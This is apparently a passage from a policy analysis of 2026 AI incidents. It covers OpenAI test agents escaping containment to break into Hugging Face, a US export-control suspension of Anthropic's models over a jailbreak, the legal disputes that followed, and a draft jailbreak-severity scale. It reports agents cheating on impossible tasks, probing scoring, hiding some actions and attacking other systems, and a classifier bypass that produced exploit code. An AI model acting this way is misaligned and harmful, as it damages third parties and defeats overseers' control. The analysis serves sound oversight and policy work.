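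OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without open access to the internet. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Agents running an unreleased OpenAI research model carried out most of the attack, and agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

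| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board and gaining forbidden internet access |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity causes an outage, and OpenAI's security team begins repairs |
| July 8 | With tests running again, agents set up a new message board |
| July 10–12 | Agents find exposed login details and break into Hugging Face |
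| July 13–19 | Agents attack OpenAI's own systems and gain administrator access to a research cluster |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents are responsible |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI links the activity to Hugging Face, informs the company and makes its own role public |

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system, which uses AI, flagged the intrusion, and its staff removed the intruder and informed law enforcement. When they tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so they used an open-weight model instead. This supports the security experts' complaint that restrictions on the best models can hinder defenders.

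OpenAI stopped the tests on July 19, about a week after the break-in, then locked away the research model and paused some of its training. It later concluded that its monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, had it been running on these tests.

OpenAI also invited two outside investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks because of a mistake in the test's design and were looking for ways to cheat. Some recognised that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their assignment but carried on. OpenAI reports that others refused to take part.

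The investigation also shows how unreliable early evidence can be. OpenAI first said that the agents had broken in to get the test answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the automatic scoring worked. They also found that agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the records examined. A regulator relying on those records in the first few days could have drawn the wrong conclusions.

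The inquiry had its own limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, focused on July 7 to 13 and relied heavily on AI tools to read the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from redactions they marked. One investigator, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI labs could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their tests.

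### Whether a government order would have helped

An order to withdraw a model from the public would not have stopped this attack, because the research model had no public users and its agents were running on OpenAI's own computers. A power that also covered work inside laboratories could have applied to them, but officials would have needed to know which company to order. Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack when it published its account on July 16. When OpenAI connected the attack to its model on July 20, it was already stopping the tests.

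An order might still have limited the damage. The agents were active in OpenAI's systems until July 19. If the government had traced the attack to OpenAI when Hugging Face reported it, officials could have told the company to stop the tests a few days earlier. No published account suggests that officials knew then where the attack came from. The president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was monitoring the situation after OpenAI's disclosure, according to a news report reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

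A better opportunity to intervene came before July 8. Staff had seen warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the signs, and the tests resumed. If OpenAI had been required to report them, an outside agency could have asked for an explanation before allowing a restart. An agency can make little use of an emergency power if it isn't told about emergencies.

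Klonick goes further and calls a kill switch the wrong remedy. Klonick argues that OpenAI failed to contain its own test, and that Congress should require incident reports, independent audits and security standards for testing, and make companies liable for harm to others. Most existing and proposed AI rules do not cover models used only inside a laboratory. Klonick also warns that a badly chosen regulatory system is hard to replace.

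The investigators' report, published four weeks after Klonick's article, complicates the claim that the models escaped only because "someone left the door open". OpenAI's controls were too weak, but the agents also worked together to get past them and sometimes hid what they were doing. Better containment would have reduced the risk, but someone would still need to be able to stop the agents when it failed. OpenAI stopped them itself in July. A legal power would matter most if a company refused to stop its agents, or wanted to restart them before it understood what had gone wrong.

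### How Lieu and Moran used the incident

Representatives Lieu, a Democrat, and Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require a working off switch and would let the Department of Homeland Security order its use. "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," Moran said in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), adding that people must remain able to control it.

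*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the sponsors' announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, cited the OpenAI incident as proof that the danger was no longer theoretical. It also said that the Commerce Department had been forced to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models, and that the bill addressed the problems behind both cases. The June order against Anthropic illustrates the lack of a law designed for the purpose. The OpenAI incident in July is a weaker example, because the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

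HotHardware concluded that the OpenAI incident would therefore fall outside the bill. A lawyer might reply that the agents had left the test once they entered another company's systems, but the bill's wording makes this uncertain. The mismatch arose because the sponsors did not write the bill in response to the incident, though they cited the incident to argue for passing it. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) points out that the draft is dated July 13, before either company had said anything in public.

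Lieu made the case more urgently in August, after Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had broken into other companies' systems during security tests. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026), he compares the bill to crash-testing cars. Developers could build models as they liked, but they or the government must be able to shut down a finished model found to have a catastrophic flaw. The comparison fits Fable 5, which Anthropic had finished and released, better than it fits the July incident, where the model chiefly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

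Supporters add that no law currently guarantees that developers can shut down their systems. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring that capability. Voters who want a working off switch may not support letting the government use it. Even the chief executive of Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, is ambivalent about giving federal officials too much authority over AI companies, according to The New York Sun. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus and wants Congress to pass the bill before the current session ends.

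### How reversible a suspension is

Anthropic took both models offline in an evening and left the models themselves intact. The suspension was technically easy to reverse, but the company needed approval from several agencies. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already solved the problem. The NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, judged the changes inadequate and asked for more. Agency heads then gradually gave their approval.

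Supporters can say the pause worked, because it produced stronger safeguards. But it also gave officials a reason to keep the model off. An official who approves its return may be blamed for a later attack, while one who asks for another test risks much less. A suspension with no end date can therefore last longer than the original evidence justifies.

Switching a model back on does not undo all the harm of suspending it. Foreign customers had learned that Washington could cut them off overnight, and Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI". The lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh, whom Bracy quotes, advised companies to plan for AI models becoming unavailable. The order gave a concrete example to support distrust that already existed. Earlier that month, the European Commission had proposed measures to reduce its dependence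 on foreign technology. Some harm to defenders may also be permanent, because restoring a model won't undo an attack made during the suspension through a flaw the model would have helped to fix.

Acting fast also increases the chance of a mistake, and mistakes can make companies less willing to warn the government again. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Nolan's report that the order could discourage AI laboratories from being open with the government. After Amazon's warning led to the June order, an Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked that the company had "snitched" on Anthropic. If companies expect that reporting a weakness will shut down a partner's product or their own, some will keep quiet, and the government will have less evidence to act on.

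OpenAI made the opposite mistake. A longer pause after the July outage, even on incomplete evidence, would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. It would also have been much less disruptive than withdrawing Fable 5, which Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule much like the one that supporters of a shutdown power want. When its monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. The rule makes sense because each pause is short and affects only a particular piece of work, and the people who order it can see the evidence and resume the work themselves.

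## The case for the power but against the way it was used

Many critics of the June 12 order to Anthropic want the government to be able to block a dangerous model, but only under a law that sets out when officials may act, what they must show and how the company can respond. When Anthropic received the order, it did not know what had triggered it or what would end it, whereas staff under OpenAI's 30-minute rule know in advance what will trigger and end a pause.

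### Proposals for a lawful shutdown

On the night of the order, Anthropic wrote that the government should use such a power in a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It had already taken this position two days earlier, when Amodei published an essay calling for a government power to block frontier models that outside testers found too risky. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes his condition that the power come with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

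Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives more detail. Its proposed rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, from companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. An independent evaluator would review each developer's own tests. The government could then block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm, for example through biological weapons or cyberattacks. Fable 5 is almost certainly large enough to be covered. But the two sides disagreed in June about how dangerous the bypass was, and they would have disagreed under these rules too, though with an outside evaluator to consult. The high threshold for blocking a model also suits Anthropic, because a jailbreak as minor as the one the company described would never meet it.

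Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, a proposal for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, concentrates on procedure. The model is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher tells a software company about a flaw privately and allows it time to make a repair. For a hosted AI model, the process would run as follows:

1. Officials describe the jailbreak to the developer in writing and in confidence.
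2. The developer has a fixed period to respond, patch its safeguards and check the patch.
3. If the patch fails, officials impose limited measures, such as extra safeguards around one behaviour or access for vetted users only.
4. Officials order a global shutdown only after trying such measures, unless there is a credible risk of catastrophic harm.
5. The developer can appeal.

Maldonado points out that the June dispute ended with a limited measure of this kind, when Commerce let about 100 vetted US institutions use Mythos 5 again. The exception for catastrophic harm is a problem because officials who believed that a bypass had unlocked a cyberweapon would have invoked it on June 12 and skipped the earlier steps. Maldonado therefore also wants a standard scale for rating jailbreaks, so that "severe risk" means the same thing to officials and developers.

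Officials would also have to show that the dangerous ability was not already available in open-weight or foreign models. Anthropic's main comparison in June, with GPT-5.5, would not have counted under this test, because GPT-5.5 is an American hosted model that the government could also restrict. The open letter's claim about a Chinese model would have mattered more. Maldonado also asks Congress to write the June 2 executive order into law, but this alone would not create a shutdown power, since the order set up a voluntary framework.

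The requirement to compare models is controversial. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts it with a rule under which a sensitive ability justifies control even if other models have it. Comparing models keeps controls rare and avoids burdening American companies for no gain in security. But a government that waits for proof that an ability is new may act too late, because it cannot take the ability back once it has spread. Hoefer adds that agencies may lack the knowledge to make such comparisons and may gradually adopt the broader rule because it is easier to apply. CAISI already tests frontier models, so the government has some of the expertise it needs, but it has not published which test results would lead to which restrictions.

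Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* uses the administration's changes of course to argue for a law. In January 2025, President Trump cancelled a Biden-era order under which Commerce would have collected the results of safety tests on powerful models. In June 2026 he set up a voluntary framework, then signed a national security memorandum stating that no company should be able to disable an AI system that US forces depend on. Ten days after setting up the framework, his administration forced two models offline. The order to Anthropic cut off allied governments that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Just Security concludes that a regulatory system would give everyone something more stable to rely on. That is true only if the law limits officials' choices, since a statute that simply authorised shutdowns would allow the same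 changes of course.

Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, observes in *What Washington must do* that after the order, the White House can no longer credibly claim that no model should ever be regulated. He blames Anthropic for overselling Mythos but still wants such decisions to be clear, transparent and free of any appearance of corruption.

### The legal basis of the order

Commerce acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its implementing regulations. Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comment that usually come before a new rule. BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

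Lutnick cited two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Under 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, BIS can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), Commerce can place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

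To defend the order in court, Commerce would have had to establish four things:

1. Export law covers AI models.
2. Letting a foreign national use a model counts as exporting it.
3. The cited provisions allow a licence requirement for foreign nationals from every country.
4. Commerce could impose the requirement without first consulting other agencies or the public.

Commerce can reasonably argue that export law covers at least part of a model. The law applies to "technology", which includes information needed to develop, produce or use other controlled items. Rozenshtein considers a model's weights (its parameters) the clearest example. A Biden-era rule had put weights on the control list, though the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. But Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated a whole model as controlled technology, and that Lutnick did not identify the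 controlled items for which Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were needed.

A valid control on weights would have covered foreign employees of Anthropic who handle them, possibly including researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards. But even a valid control would not have covered ordinary users, because the weights stay on the provider's servers. To cut off customers, Commerce had to treat the use of a model as an export.

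### Whether answering a prompt releases a model

The "deemed export" rule, which led Anthropic to cut off Americans too, applies only to a "release" of technology or source code, the form of a program that programmers write and read. The law treats a release to a foreign person as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, a company that gives controlled source code to a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa in Seattle is treated as having exported it to Canada. US permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

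A customer of Fable 5 receives much less than that engineer. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily count as a release, and that "potential access" to technology does not count because it does not reveal the technology. BIS also said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown reports that companies rely widely on these opinions, which are still on the BIS website.

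Critics also infer that Commerce did not already have this power from the Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House passed in January to extend export controls to remote access. This inference is weaker than the argument from BIS's own opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

Commerce's best reply is that access to a model can give away some of what its weights contain, because a foreign laboratory may be able to copy the model's abilities from its outputs, a technique called distillation. Anthropic could hardly dismiss this danger, since it has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have distilled its models.

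The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing a model's answers to object code, the form of ordinary software that a computer runs and that people can hardly read. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though an engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from it. The essay argues that if this risk is not enough to bring object code under the rule, the risk of distillation should not bring a model's answers under it.

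The comparison is persuasive for users inside the United States, but the exclusion does not settle whether serving users abroad is an export. Distillation also takes a huge number of questions, so it is a better reason to limit bulk use or block suspected laboratories than to forbid every foreign national from asking any questions.

Rozenshtein suggests a way for Commerce to avoid the problem. An individual answer might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop or use software for cyberattacks. The user plainly receives the answer, so nobody would need to decide whether the model had been released. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs. Answers that the models have not yet generated also look like the "potential access" that BIS says is not a release.

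This theory would support a narrower order against dangerous answers. Rozenshtein recognises that, to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards could not keep those answers from foreign users. Commerce's legal case would then depend on how serious the bypass was.

### The order's breadth and speed

The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, yet Lutnick required a licence for nationals of every foreign country, including close allies. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for a finding of risk, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

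The government can reply that a ban limited to a few countries would have been easy to evade, because diversion often runs through third countries. A Chinese intelligence officer, for example, could use an account registered in Singapore. Lutnick's second letter, of June 26, fits this explanation. According to Axios, it said that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks". The argument is stronger for Fable 5, which anyone could sign up for, than for Mythos 5, which went only to organisations that Anthropic had selected.

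The provision on emerging technologies could support a broader control, but it raises a procedural issue. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick the letter published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that, on their reading, the same section of the law requires. They also requested the technical evidence and asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem. Kessler answered in July that the law did not require an interagency review.

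Commerce therefore seems to need the speed of one provision and the breadth of the other. The word "interim" supports its case, because officials would normally impose an interim control before completing the full process. But if an interim control can cover any model and any foreign national for as long as officials like, the required process does little to restrain them.

Another possible defence for Anthropic was that the regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated, and Fable 5 had been available to the public for three days. Commerce could answer that no customer had received a copy of the software, but that would be hard to reconcile with its own case that giving people access to the model counted as releasing it.

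Rozenshtein wrote three days after the order that it had a "facially plausible" legal framework, though he doubted that remote use of a model is an export. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". The critics have the better argument on access, because BIS had agreed with them for years. The government's case is strongest for the weights and for particular dangerous answers, but Lutnick's order went well beyond both.

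### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company and Anthropic customer, sued the government in Washington on June 23. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model. It also employed developers who worked from Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked a judge to strike down the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement.

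Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers. TechRadar's *Way out of line* reported that Legion also argued that no existing export classification covered access to cloud-hosted AI models. Legion stressed that Anthropic "took no independent action to restrict Legion's access", because it had to show that the government had caused its loss even though Anthropic had switched off the model.

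Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress protects from controls under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind many US sanctions. This argument was less promising, because Lutnick had relied on the export control act, which lacks that protection.

No judge decided any of these questions. Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Diana Shutzer, Legion's lawyer, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

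A suspension of a few weeks will usually end before an ordinary lawsuit reaches a decision. Commerce could therefore send a similar letter to another developer even though no court had upheld this one. A right of appeal would do little to prevent this unless the court had to rule within days.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

If officials do not have to publish a standard, they can more easily single out a company they dislike. The main evidence for this worry is Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts over dangers such as spying or sabotage. Or he might instead declare its technology essential to national security and compel it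 to supply the military without restrictions.

Anthropic refused, and Hegseth applied the label. President Trump also told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. She wrote in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a proper chance to respond. The government's whole written rationale was a four-page memorandum, which officials produced after taking two of the three disputed measures. They conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI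 model. Their remaining argument was that they could not trust the company, partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. Judge Gregory Katsas concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under that law or the Constitution (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

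The two courts applied different statutes, which explains part of the difference. But Anthropic made constitutional arguments in both courts, and the judges also disagreed about how far to trust officials on national security. At the same hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao worried that Anthropic's model was unpredictable. Other AI models are unpredictable too, so a test based on unpredictability alone would let the Pentagon choose which developer to exclude.

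The Pentagon's defenders answer that Anthropic differed from its competitors in what it demanded. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin overlooked the uncertainty that arises when an important supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Lin found, however, that the limits on military use existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. She also accepted that the Pentagon could buy from someone else, but objected to penalties that went far beyond ending a contract.

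On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in mid-November. Lawfare's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* presents a rehearing as likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

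### Whether the dispute influenced the June order

Hegseth made officials' denial of any link harder to believe by celebrating the export controls and writing that "every passing day" confirmed the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Rozenshtein also noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities, though officials said no other model had reached Mythos's level.

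There is also good evidence against retaliation. The complaint came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and the NSA reviewed it. Commerce lifted the controls in less than three weeks and let government agencies return to Mythos 5 before most other users. Judge Lin's findings concern what Hegseth and the president did in February and March, so they do not establish Lutnick's motive in June. But she did find that officials had used a national security power to punish the same company a few months earlier.

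Suspicion of favouritism can do damage even if it is wrong. Just Security quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who blames Anthropic for inviting government control but called the order "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI". If Commerce had published a standard and applied it to every developer, officials could have pointed to it when critics accused them of bias.

### Whether officials had another fast tool

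Supporters of the order can accept many of these criticisms and still defend the decision. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless finds the government's case persuasive. Loveless argues that if officials believed a jailbreak had exposed dangerous abilities to foreigners, the cautious course was to stop access first and "adjudicate the technical merits later". Mayer Brown similarly describes Commerce as using "the tools at its disposal", and notes that the department could still write more precise controls.

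The alternatives were not obviously better. The Treasury already uses sanctions to restrict some cloud services for Russia, so sanctions law is a more natural fit for restricting access to a model. But IEEPA protects informational materials, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter. Commerce could have added a new category to its control list, but it would first have had to define which models the category covered. The defenders are probably right that nothing else would have worked by that Friday evening.

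The administration had so few tools partly because it had cancelled the Biden-era plan to collect safety test results, abandoned the rule on model weights and made its own framework voluntary.

Lutnick could have used the same letter to give his reasons, set a date to review the controls and list what Anthropic had to fix. He could also have exempted trusted users of Mythos 5 from the start instead of waiting until June 26. Officials could have started with the 111 organisations they had already approved to use its predecessor. Fable 5 was harder to restrict selectively because it had far too many users to vet in one evening.

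## Whether the bypass gave attackers anything new

In the officials' view, the bypass put Mythos's hacking abilities within reach of anyone with a Fable 5 account, while Anthropic held that it gave users only what several older models would provide on request. Commerce's best legal argument, that some of the model's answers were themselves dangerous technology, also depends on whether the bypass gave attackers anything new. Most of the public evidence on that question comes from Anthropic.

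### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find and fix flaws that it had at first declined to look for. In one case, they got it to write exploit code. The public knows what their report says only through Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, who read it at the company's request.

Anthropic's and Moussouris's accounts differ in some details. On June 12, Anthropic described a small number of minor, already known flaws but did not mention any exploit code, which it disclosed on June 30. Moussouris, writing for Luta Security, mentioned flaws that the researchers had planted in new code, which nobody outside Amazon could have known about, and scripts for testing repairs. The scripts and the exploit code may be the same thing, since a test of a repair can also demonstrate the flaw. Even so, Anthropic's first statement left out the exploit code, the detail most likely to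 worry officials.

During the suspension, Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done. It reported that many could find the same flaws, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also tried the exploit demonstration on eight models, and all of them could reproduce it. Five were Anthropic's own (Opus 4.8, 4.7 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5), and the others were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.7. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so its success is good evidence that the demonstration took no special skill.

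These results concern only the flaws in Amazon's report. A test that every model passes cannot show how much more the strongest one can do. To find out, someone would have to use the technique on code with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find, and see whether Fable 5 found them too. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". That could mean that the company ran such a test, or only that Amazon's report contained no evidence of those capabilities.

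Anthropic also did not publish how many attempts each model needed. A model that finds a flaw once in fifty tries is much less useful to an attacker than one that finds it every time. Amazon's report may contain better evidence on this point, since Moussouris says the researchers gave the same requests to Mythos and an Opus model. But she did not describe how the three models' answers differed.

### What officials said the bypass exposed

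The administration's side claimed in Fox Business that the bypass had opened Mythos's full hacking abilities. It made a weaker claim in Axios, where sources said only that Amazon had reached "portions" of Mythos that posed a threat to national security. Anthropic could almost accept the weaker claim, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, so any security work that gets past the classifiers draws on some portion of Mythos. The two sides would then disagree only about whether that portion was dangerous.

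Amodei argued in three phone calls with officials that the bypass did not let people use the model without its guardrails, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, which cites Politico.

Kahn explains that Mythos was notable because it could find several flaws and combine them into a complete attack without human help. It was also the first model to complete both test ranges that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to measure hacking ability. Neither public account of Amazon's report describes anything like this, and Kahn concludes that the technique, as Moussouris described it, did not unlock the most potent of Mythos's abilities.

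The suspicion about China is weaker evidence about the bypass than it first appears. Nolan wrote that, according to Semafor, the US government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak that Amazon discovered. But in the version of the story updated on June 13, Albergotti mentioned only a suspicion that such a group had accessed Mythos. A group that already had Mythos, with its lighter safeguards, would not have needed a way around Fable 5's. If a foreign intelligence service had chosen to use the bypass, that would have been much better evidence that it was useful to attackers.

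The suspicion may have begun with the South Korean telecommunications company on Anthropic's list of partners. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request. They write that other news accounts suggest this was SK Telecom, which denied there was any basis for linking it with China. The source said the request came weeks before the order, so it would have concerned the earlier Mythos model and could not have involved a bypass of Fable 5.

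Amazon, Anthropic and the government have all seen Amazon's report, but none of them has published it. The results of the government's own tests, the warnings from the five other companies and the basis for the suspicion about China are also secret. Amazon could clear up much of the dispute by releasing its report without the dangerous details, but its spokesperson said the company does not share details of its discussions with governments. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and also sells cloud services to the government, so we can't infer much from its silence about which account is right.

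*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several other independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 before the shutdown because the model refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some testers also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic would have kept a copy.

Anthropic has the better case on the public evidence. It named the models it had tested and described what they did, and both Amazon and the government had the report they would need to check those claims. Officials published a conclusion without a comparison of their own. Nobody has described evidence that the technique worked on harder problems, though officials may have had some.

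### How Fable 5's classifiers sort requests

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of the requests it wants the model's classifiers to block, sorted into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, smuggling out stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block for now |
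| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, managing patches, fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow |

Prohibited requests help attackers far more than defenders. Security professionals routinely do high-risk dual-use work, which differs from crime in who does it and with whose permission. Anthropic plans to block all such work in Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it trusts.

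The safety margin, the probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks as a precaution, consists largely of low-risk dual-use requests, with some benign ones.

Finding a flaw can be high-risk or low-risk, depending on whether other models could find it too. This is a sensible way to define uplift, but it is hard to apply. A classifier has to estimate how hard the flaw was to find, using the request and the answer. The right classification also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. Requests for repairs are hard to classify too, because the model must first find any flaw that the user has not identified. A request that looks benign can therefore involve work from a riskier category, which is roughly what happened in Amazon's tests.

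Anthropic considers the behaviour Amazon found to be within the safety margin. This is reasonable for finding the flaws, since weaker models found them too, but harder to accept for writing the exploit code. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk dual use, and writes that it blocks "the automatic generation of exploits". Read literally, this means Fable 5 once did something its classifiers should have stopped altogether. Officials could have made that complaint without claiming anything about Mythos's full abilities.

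Anthropic can answer that the demonstration gave attackers nothing new, because even Haiku 4.5 could write it. Moussouris's account also suggests that the researchers did part of the work by hand rather than generating all of it automatically. These are good reasons to think the failure did no harm, but they do not explain why the classifiers missed the demonstration or show whether they would have caught a more dangerous exploit requested in the same way.

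### The draft severity scale

To supply the missing measure of how serious a jailbreak is, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Evaluators score a jailbreak on four axes:

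- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or types of attack the same technique works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public technique gets the highest score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

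The sum of the scores determines a provisional level, which evaluators can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software or if the developer had no quick way to fix it. But if the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a popular piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw at that time, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have helped an attacker a great deal and been severe. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would give an attacker nothing new today and its level would fall to CJS-0.

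The rule can also understate what a jailbreak can do. An evaluator who tries a jailbreak only on Log4Shell today will rate it CJS-0, even if it would help a model find an equally serious flaw that nobody knows about yet. Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already public for part of their test, so a low score on that part would not be very reassuring. The flaws they planted in new code are better evidence because no model could have learned about them in training, but only if they were hard to find. Anthropic described the flaws it had reviewed as relatively simple.

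The table applies the draft scale to each side's version of the June facts. The ratings are the writer's own, and neither Anthropic nor the government has endorsed them.

| Axis | Anthropic's version | The officials' stronger claim |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because weaker models could do the same | At or near the maximum, because attackers gain Mythos's abilities |
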